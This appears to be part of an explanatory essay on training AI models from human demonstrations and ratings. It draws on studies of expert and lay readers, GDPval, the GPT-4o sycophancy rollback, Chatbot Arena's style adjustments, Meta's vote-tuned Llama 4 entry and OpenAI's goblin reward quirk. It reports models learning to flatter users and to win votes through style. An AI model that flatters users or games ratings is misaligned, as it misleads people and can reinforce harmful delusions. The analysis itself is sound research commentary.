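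The critique shows that a better-informed reward can make a model more accurate, but not that the remaining mistakes are easy to catch. The corrected model gave wrong answers 28% of the time. If people accepted 70% of those wrong answers, the same rate as in the original study, they would accept a mistake in about 20% of cases. The starting model was wrong 51% of the time, and people accepted 47% of its wrong answers, or 24% of all cases. The corrected model would therefore mislead users slightly less often overall, even though each mistake would be harder to spot.

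## Studies of expert writers and general readers as judges

Skilled raters might be harder to sway, since someone trained to write fiction should notice when a passage only looks like good prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 trained writers as both demonstrators and raters, and showed the same pairs of texts to 516 college-educated general readers. The two groups disagreed sharply about the models' prose until the researchers changed how one of the models was trained.

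### Imitating fifty authors

Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing at a leading American university. They wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. For each excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what should happen, based on a real passage by that author. Writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

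Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For a second condition, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 celebrated living authors, who served as the demonstrators. The researchers cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage.

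Judges saw two excerpts with the same content, one written by a human and one by a model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. There were 10,920 judgements in total.

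### Reading the odds ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an excerpt that wins three votes in four has odds of 3. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers chose the model's excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the model and a ratio below 1 favours the human. Every vote for one excerpt is a vote against the other, so the second odds are the first turned upside down, and dividing by them squares the result. If p is the model's share of the votes,

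odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

A ratio of 0.13 therefore corresponds to odds of about 0.36, or 27% of the votes. The researchers describe the trained writers' ratios as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human work, but the votes favored it by less than three to one. The table converts every ratio this way, and the resulting shares for the fine-tuned model match the probabilities the researchers give.

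| | Prompted models: odds ratio | Model's share of votes | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | Model's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompted models, the two groups' choices imply rewards of opposite sign. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the trained writers' choices put the human excerpts about 1.0 ahead on quality, while the general readers' choices put them 0.3 behind. Each pair received 19 votes from general readers and only three from trained writers. If a developer pooled all the votes, the model would win about 53% of them, and the reward would favor the model despite the trained writers' strong preference for the human excerpts.

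The trained writers' judgments agreed with the demonstrations, which their own peers had written. The conflict appeared only when less practised readers did the judging. This could happen because ratings go wrong when raters lack the demonstrators' skill, or simply because trained writers share a taste they learned from their teachers.

### Better demonstrations

Fine-tuning removed much of the conflict. The gap between the two groups on quality shrank from 31 percentage points to 12, and both now favoured the model. The change came from imitating better demonstrators rather than from training on ratings. These demonstrators had published the kind of prose that the 28 writers were trying to produce in an afternoon.

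The trained writers now preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to their peers' writing, which fits the claim that people can recognise better work than they can produce. But their preference on quality was modest. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.16 to 3.02, corresponds to between 52% and 63% of the votes. That interval accounts for each reader's repeated judgements but not for the small number of texts, since the fine-tuned models contributed only 30 excerpts, one per author.

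The model also had advantages over the writers. It had trained on everything the author had published, up to 22 books in Haruki Murakami's case, while the writers worked from 20 passages. The researchers generated a new excerpt when one omitted required content or copied the author's words. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, which may have pleased readers who like smooth prose. Training on more books did not raise the win rate, however, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the whole result.

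None of this tests the claimed ceiling on imitation, because nobody compared the model with the authors whose work it was trained on. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, that readers might have recognised the original passages or found them online. The fine-tuned model beat people imitating Atwood, but it may still write worse than Atwood herself.

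### Clichés and other signs of a machine

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers didn't see Pangram's scores, but they tended to reject the prompted excerpts that scored highest. General readers hardly minded those excerpts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that clichés helped explain the link between high detection scores and rejection by trained writers. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the possible clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers reviewed the lists separately, and a phrase counted only if both agreed. The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link cliché density accounted for. The estimate was 16.4% for the prompted excerpts and 1.3%, indistinguishable from zero, for the fine-tuned ones.

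The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reversed the preference by removing such quirks. That is plausible, but clichés can explain only a small part of the reversal, since they and two other measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter of the link. Most of what the trained writers disliked was something else. The drop to 1.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because once almost no excerpt scored as machine-written, there was little rejection left for clichés to explain.

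The quirks may come from ratings. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4o on human feedback, and the word-choice experiments described earlier suggest that such tuning can teach a model a house style. Fine-tuning on novels could then have worked partly by removing that style. The study had no version of GPT-4o from before that tuning, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the style and how much from learning to write better.

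### Agreement, error and taste

Trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. The researchers measured this with kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

| Kappa | Prompted: quality | Prompted: style | Fine-tuned: quality | Fine-tuned: style |
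|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| General readers | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A kappa of 0.67 means that two trained writers picked the same excerpt about five times in six. Their votes on those pairs split only 58 to 42 in the model's favour, so the excerpt they agreed on was sometimes the model's and sometimes the human's. The narrow margin therefore reflects shared judgments about particular excerpts rather than a slight general preference for the model's prose.

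A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, when chance alone would give 51%. Agreement this low could come from careless readers or from consistent readers with different tastes. Suppose that 57% of readers always prefer the more ornate excerpt, the other 43% always prefer the plainer one, and the model's excerpt is always the more ornate. Every reader is then consistent, but every pair splits 57 to 43 and kappa is zero. Readers who chose at random, with a 57% chance of picking the model's excerpt, would produce the same figures.

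Collecting more votes will reveal the preference that readers share if low agreement comes from random error. But if it comes from differences in taste, more votes will only measure the mix of tastes, and a reward model trained on them will learn the preferences of an average reader who may not exist. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by showing people the same pair twice, or by checking whether a reader's choices on some pairs predict that reader's choices on others.

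Some evidence supports taste as the explanation. Every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI system write their reasons. Taste is a weaker explanation in the style task, where readers could see the author's own passage on the screen. When the other excerpt came from a prompted model, the trained writers mostly agreed that the human excerpt was closer to the author's passage, while the general readers split evenly. Some general readers were probably missing visible differences.

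### What readers said they were rewarding

The companion study examines those written reasons. It involved the same 28 writers and has matching agreement figures, so its expert results are best treated as a recount of the same judgements, not a replication. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 131 general readers, five to a pair, and decided each pair by majority vote. Trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of prompted pairs. This is higher than the 73% of their individual votes that went to the human excerpt, because majority voting enlarges any lead. After fine-tuning, they preferred the model's excerpt in 62.2% of pairs, and general readers preferred it in 68.9%.

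The companion study found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but the larger study did. The estimates are compatible, since a study with ninety majority decisions per group can easily miss a gap that is detectable with about two thousand individual judgements.

General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Trained writers wrote longer explanations (an average of 126 words, compared with 79), quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. In one pair of excerpts about a character called Kant, a trained writer praised one excerpt for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang. A general reader had to reread that excerpt and preferred the other for its simple language. Both noticed the same property but valued it differently, so neither choice seems to be a mistake.

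In another case, a general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. The complaint is a sound report of what that reader enjoys, but Wallace was famous for long sentences, so they should count in the excerpt's favour when judging how well it imitates him.

Trained writers may also favor easy prose. The researchers later interviewed 21 of them, after sending each one examples in which a judge had preferred the model's writing. One writer admitted "looking primarily for just readability" and perhaps choosing the easier excerpt over the more distinctive one. Another had expected to be able to tell AI writing apart and was "pretty horrified". These remarks are weak evidence of how the writers had judged at the time, because the writers had since learned which excerpts were the model's, they had good reason to disown the choice, and the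 examples included only cases where the model had won.

### Two kinds of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, come closer to testing whether individual readers are consistent. They combined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of topics and swings in emotion. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, based on the differences between them. They grouped readers by the features that the predictions relied on most.

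The program divided the judges into two groups without information about who was an expert. One group was mainly general readers, whose choices depended on readability, vocabulary and sentence complexity. The other was mainly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on range of themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and the movement of emotion. Literature students appeared in both groups.

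In the largest group of general readers, the model's stories were more popular. These stories had a better readability score but also longer, more deeply nested sentences, so the readers were not simply choosing the easiest text. Experts liked stories that were less uniformly cheerful and whose sentences followed less predictably from one another. Ordinary preference training could conflict with these expert preferences. Marco and colleagues cite earlier work in which aligning models with human preferences lowered a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%.

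These groups may partly reflect differences in the stories as well as in the readers. The collections that used experts also compared the models with much better human writers, as seen in the four collections for which the researchers compare readers' choices most closely.

| Readers | Human stories by | Model stories by | Model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
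| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 different models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

A business student might also have preferred Pron to GPT-4. The choice of stories could affect the groups themselves, because a feature that barely varies within a collection cannot help predict anyone's choices there. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes. The experiment with 28 writers avoids this problem by giving both groups the same pairs, so it is stronger evidence that expertise changes what people choose. *The Reader is the Metric* adds that readers' choices follow patterns a program can learn, as one would expect if readers disagree partly because their tastes differ.

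### Professionals judging professional work

Business documents have a clearer purpose than fiction, which has no correct answer and whose readers may want different things. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, to turn real pieces of their work into tasks. The professionals averaged 14 years' experience, and a typical task took seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the first professional's version with a model's, without being told which was which.

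The graders judged more carefully than most raters in this field. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average, while the lawyers described in the previous section typically spent under two minutes. Even so, two graders agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison had two equally likely outcomes, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42, close to the trained writers' figure for the quality of prompted excerpts. The graders may also have guessed where some work came from, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself.

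In the original results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy and following instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that both models did worse on plain text than on several other kinds of file, and suggests that neat design influenced the graders. But the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

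Appearance is not always a surface cue, either. GPT-5 left stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs until the researchers told it to inspect its pages and check its work more carefully. The new instructions removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would object to those squares too. Unlike a confident tone in an answer, layout is part of the quality of a slide presentation.

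The scores have since risen quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026) put the best model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes, so 84.9% means that judges preferred the professional's version in about 15% of comparisons, but it doesn't separate the model's wins from ties.

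OpenAI's announcements give no later figure of this kind. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA v2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from the same tasks. GDPval-AA v2 uses Elo ratings, which express the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale and do not by themselves give a win rate against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer model's work would win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

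By the spring of 2026, people in these occupations usually rated work unlike their own as at least equal to it. As in the earlier studies, a win rate cannot separate skill from the appearance of skill. It also compares work with a colleague's version rather than testing whether anyone could use it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the Epoch AI study mentioned earlier, judged six models on tasks from Epoch's own work by the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it. The tasks also differ, since GDPval supplies the full context in a precise request. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to work out more of the context themselves.

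## What happened when deployed systems followed user ratings

In the studies described so far, researchers picked the raters and usually told them what to judge. Companies that run chatbots also receive ratings from their customers, who get no instructions and rate answers only when they choose to. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That month OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model trained partly on those ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

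### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. After supervised fine-tuning, the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

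OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could do this. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the clicks put the flattering one 3 points ahead. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on the clicks, the frank answer leads by 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6). With weights of 70% and 30%, it trails by 0.2 (0.7 − 0.9). By the formula used earlier for word choice, with a penalty weight of 0.05, a model that started out evenly split would go from writing the frank answer 98% of the time to writing it 2% of the time.

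Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide launches measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their clicks, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

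The doubts came from experienced staff who test each model by talking to it, some of whom thought this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that they worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts agree that the company gave more weight to its good numbers than to the unease of some expert testers.

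The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which the model had just been trained to earn. An answer that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. The OpenAI experiments of 2020 to 2022 were circular in the same way, but their raters at least had criteria to apply.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

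The complaints do not prove that most people disliked the update. If nine users in ten had enjoyed it, the other tenth would still have been 50 million people. People may also enjoy one flattering answer and resent the twentieth, which a click on a single answer can't record. OpenAI's stronger reason for calling the launch a mistake was that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, regardless of what users clicked.

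The rollback did not remove the flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version partly for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Users and paid raters

A ChatGPT user's thumbs-up is a different kind of evidence from the rankings that OpenAI's contractors produced for InstructGPT. The contractors had criteria to follow and several answers to the same prompt to compare. ChatGPT users judge a single answer by whatever standard they like, often on a question they could not have answered themselves. Their click records whether the answer pleased them at the time, before anyone has acted on the advice. Flattery can sway paid raters too, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest, but an employer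 can tell them to mark it down and check whether they do.

The GPT-4o case also provides limited evidence about demonstrations, because the expert testers judged the model's answers rather than writing better ones. OpenAI has not said what made up its primary reward signal. If much of it came from trained raters, the update weakened one set of ratings in favour of another.

Average user ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if all seven clicked thumbs-down, the average would barely change, and someone whose delusions the chatbot was confirming might well click thumbs-up.

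### How the Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Public votes also decide the rankings on the website Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. At the time of the last change, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users. Each visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. The site estimates each model's strength by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes.

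In August 2024 the research group behind the site tried to separate style from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s is a model's strength, and the four z's measure how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each z starts as the difference divided by the sum, so a 20-token gap gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The researchers rescaled these measures to make them comparable, then estimated the strengths and the γ's together from all the votes.

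Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead on the rescaled length measure raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, which is enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard where many models are close together.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
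|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from ten places above Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to one place below it. The top model kept its rank, so a style that voters like does not explain every high rank.

The adjusted table estimates which model would win if the answers matched in length and formatting. It does not measure correctness, since voters may have other tastes that the formula leaves out. The formula can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better, so the formula may attribute to length a preference that was really for substance. The study of lawyers described earlier deliberately varied the length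 of documents, whereas this analysis only observes votes already cast.

The preference seems steady. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports fairly stable style coefficients between April and July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard where raters also showed strong preferences for length and formatting, and which also adjusts for them.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

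A company that knows what Arena voters like can tune a model to suit them. Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. The post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one the public could download.

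The Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, and the rules did not expressly forbid customised entries. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

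The drop from second to 32nd suggests that tuning for votes can raise a model by about 30 places, although Meta did not publish exactly how the two versions differed. People who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different version from the one that earned it. The same public judged both, so the drop does not show that the experimental version was less accurate or less useful. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

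In the published contests, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the Arena's adjustment to tone and emoji. Experimental Maverick then fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero (−0.004), compared with 0.238 for length, so the emoticons may have won few votes even though they attracted attention. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

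Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 policy, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release must be identical to the one released to the public. Otherwise, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. Companies may still test several unreleased variants privately and see the results. A company that releases the highest-scoring variant is using votes to select a model, much as WebGPT used a reward model to select among 64 drafts. Arena treats the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. These new votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters like the variant's style.

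### Goblins

As one remedy after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that users would be able to choose ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of 2026, which resulted from training for a feature of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and later models used it even more, mostly in metaphors.

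A personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers did. It was instructed to use playful language, which could explain part of the difference. OpenAI's staff therefore compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

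That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread, and that reusing the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning could reinforce it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, discouraging mentions of goblins.

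This diagnosis is more specific than the one for GPT-4o, where several changes were released together. But OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward and does not say that user votes shaped it, so the case is evidence about learned rewards in general rather than about the public's taste. The case also complicates comparisons between demonstrations and ratings. When a developer uses highly rewarded outputs as demonstrations, the two signals may agree because one came from the other, so their agreement is no reason to trust either.

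Cases like GPT-4o and the goblins show that a flawed reward can get past a leading laboratory's checks and into a product with hundreds of millions of users. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because companies choose what to publish and nobody counts the updates that went well. The cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to notice, such as overuse of a word like "goblin" that anyone can search for, rather than a habit of slightly overstating the evidence. No company has released a matching model trained without the ratings, so the cases cannot show that demonstrations would have done better.

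### Needs that demonstrators did not anticipate

Users know things that demonstrators have to guess, such as what the user wanted from the answer. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Demonstrators working from the previous year's idea of the product would probably have written few examples of such conversations.

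The Arena's votes contain a smaller example. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants a joking insult rather than a polite answer. They did not test this explanation, but a demonstrator told to be courteous would be unlikely to write the insult.

Users may reveal a need that is hard to meet by following their ratings. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a friendlier manner, which is a reasonable way to handle a difference in taste. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and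 a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Daily use of a chatbot does not reliably show that it is helping. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. In either case, a company that counted return visits as approval would have recorded these users as its most satisfied.

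## Methods for combining the two signals

A developer who has both demonstrations and comparisons can use both. Each kind of data leaves several rewards possible, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the two together leave fewer, provided that each rules out some rewards the other allows. The proof assumes that the learner interprets both kinds correctly. When demonstrations and comparisons imply opposite rewards, at least one interpretation is wrong, and any method that trains on both needs a rule for which to prioritize. Developers rarely write that rule down. It usually follows from a setting they chose for another reason, such as how many demonstrations they could afford.

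### Atari games in 2018

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined the two signals in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), before language models became the main application. They trained a system to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The system first imitated games played by an expert tester. A rater then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. They trained a reward model on up to 6,800 of these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. In most runs, the rater was a program with access to the true score.

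The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outplayed humans in two, Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons alone produced no progress, presumably because a rater can't reward a good move that the system never makes. Jeon and colleagues later found the same pattern in small simulated environments. When their robot requested whichever kind of feedback it estimated would be most informative, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

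Because the games have a score, the researchers could also see when each signal was wrong. Demonstrations made the system worse at Enduro, where the expert had played relatively poorly. The researchers also created comparisons without a rater, by pairing the system's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. These comparisons helped in the three games that needed the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

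Human raters did clearly worse than the scoring program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to prefer clips in which the system seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting reward trapped it in repetitive, useless behaviour. Demonstrations did not prevent over-optimisation. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new system against it, the predicted reward rose in three games while the real score collapsed. They saw no lasting problem of this kind when raters kept comparing new clips during training.

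### One reward fitted to both

In ordinary RLHF, demonstrations shape the starting model but play no part in training the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit a single reward R to both kinds of data. They look for the R that maximises

w · L₁ + L₂.

L₂ is the average log-probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the raters' choices. L₁ is the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the policy that maximizes R with the usual KL penalty. The weight w sets how much the demonstrations count, and setting it to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

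Training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the language model against the current reward. The second updates the reward model to raise the reward of demonstrations relative to the language model's current answers, and the reward of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Li and colleagues trained small Pythia models on conversations from Anthropic and scored the results with a separate reward model. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, their joint method scored 1.17 and ordinary RLHF scored 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over six standard benchmarks was 59.5% before this training, 63.2% after direct preference optimisation and 64.8% after the joint method. The jointly trained reward model also did slightly better on a benchmark for reward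 models (72.6% against 71.2%), mostly because it scored 7.5 points higher on reasoning.

None of these tests included a real conflict between the two signals. The "demonstrations" in the Anthropic data were replies that raters had already chosen over others, so they agreed with the comparisons by design. For the larger model, an OpenAI model wrote the demonstrations and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. In the tests on simulated robots, which have a true reward, the demonstrations came from a better controller than either option in the comparisons, so both kinds of data favoured better movement. The experiments are good evidence that two agreeing signals can reinforce each other, particularly when one is scarce.

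### How the amount of data decides

Li and colleagues also worked out what their method does with a fixed list of possible answers, so we can apply it to the two invented prompts from earlier. On both, 95% of demonstrators wrote the plain answer and 75% of raters chose the other one, which was superb on Prompt 1 and wrong on Prompt 2. Let d be the plain answer's reward minus the other answer's reward, so that a negative d favours the other answer.

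If each demonstration and each comparison counts as one observation, the joint method adds them up:

d = ln[(plain demonstrations + plain votes) / (other demonstrations + other votes)].

Suppose the developer buys 20 demonstrations, which split 19 to 1 in favor of the plain answer, and 100 comparisons, which split 25 to 75 against it. Then d = ln(44/76) ≈ −0.55, and the other answer wins. With 100 demonstrations, split 95 to 5, and the same comparisons, d = ln(120/80) ≈ +0.41, and the plain answer wins. The sign of d changes at the 56th demonstration, so the developer's budget determines which answer wins, even though the demonstrators' skill and the raters' care are the same in both cases.

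Weighting each signal by its amount of data makes sense when the only errors are random. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. Pooling gives the first answer a probability of 56/110, or 51%, which is close to the correct 50%. Ordinary RLHF gives it 60%, because it follows the split in the ten comparisons.

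They show that ordinary RLHF adds the two rewards instead of the counts. The demonstrations give the starting model its odds, and the reward from the comparisons then multiplies them. With λ as the weight of the KL penalty, the plain answer's lead in the final model is

d = ln 19 − (ln 3)/λ.

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this formula, so 20 and 100 give the same result. The result does change with the penalty weight, λ. At λ = 1, d is about +1.85 and the model writes the plain answer 86% of the time. At λ = 0.37, the two signals cancel out. At λ = 0.1, d is about −8.0 and the plain answer appears about three times in ten thousand. The penalty therefore affects how far the raters can overrule the demonstrators, although developers usually think of it as protection against over-optimisation.

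### Reliability coefficients

A more deliberate approach is to specify how reliable each group is. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, each kind of feedback can have its own reliability coefficient β, and the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the observations.

Suppose the developer gives demonstrations a coefficient of 0.2 and comparisons a coefficient of 1. The formula then expects a share σ(0.2d) of demonstrators to write the plain answer and a share σ(d) of raters to choose it. With 100 of each, the best-fitting d solves

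0.2 · [95 − 100σ(0.2d)] + [25 − 100σ(d)] = 0.

Each bracket is the difference between the observed and expected number of plain answers. The solution is d ≈ −0.64, which favors the other answer in the case where pooling favored the plain one. Counting each demonstration as a fifth of an observation is slightly different and would give −0.55 again.

However, the fit is very poor. At d = −0.64, the formula predicts that about 47 of the 100 demonstrators would write the plain answer, but 95 did. A low coefficient means that people choose almost at random, which is inconsistent with 95% of them making the same choice.

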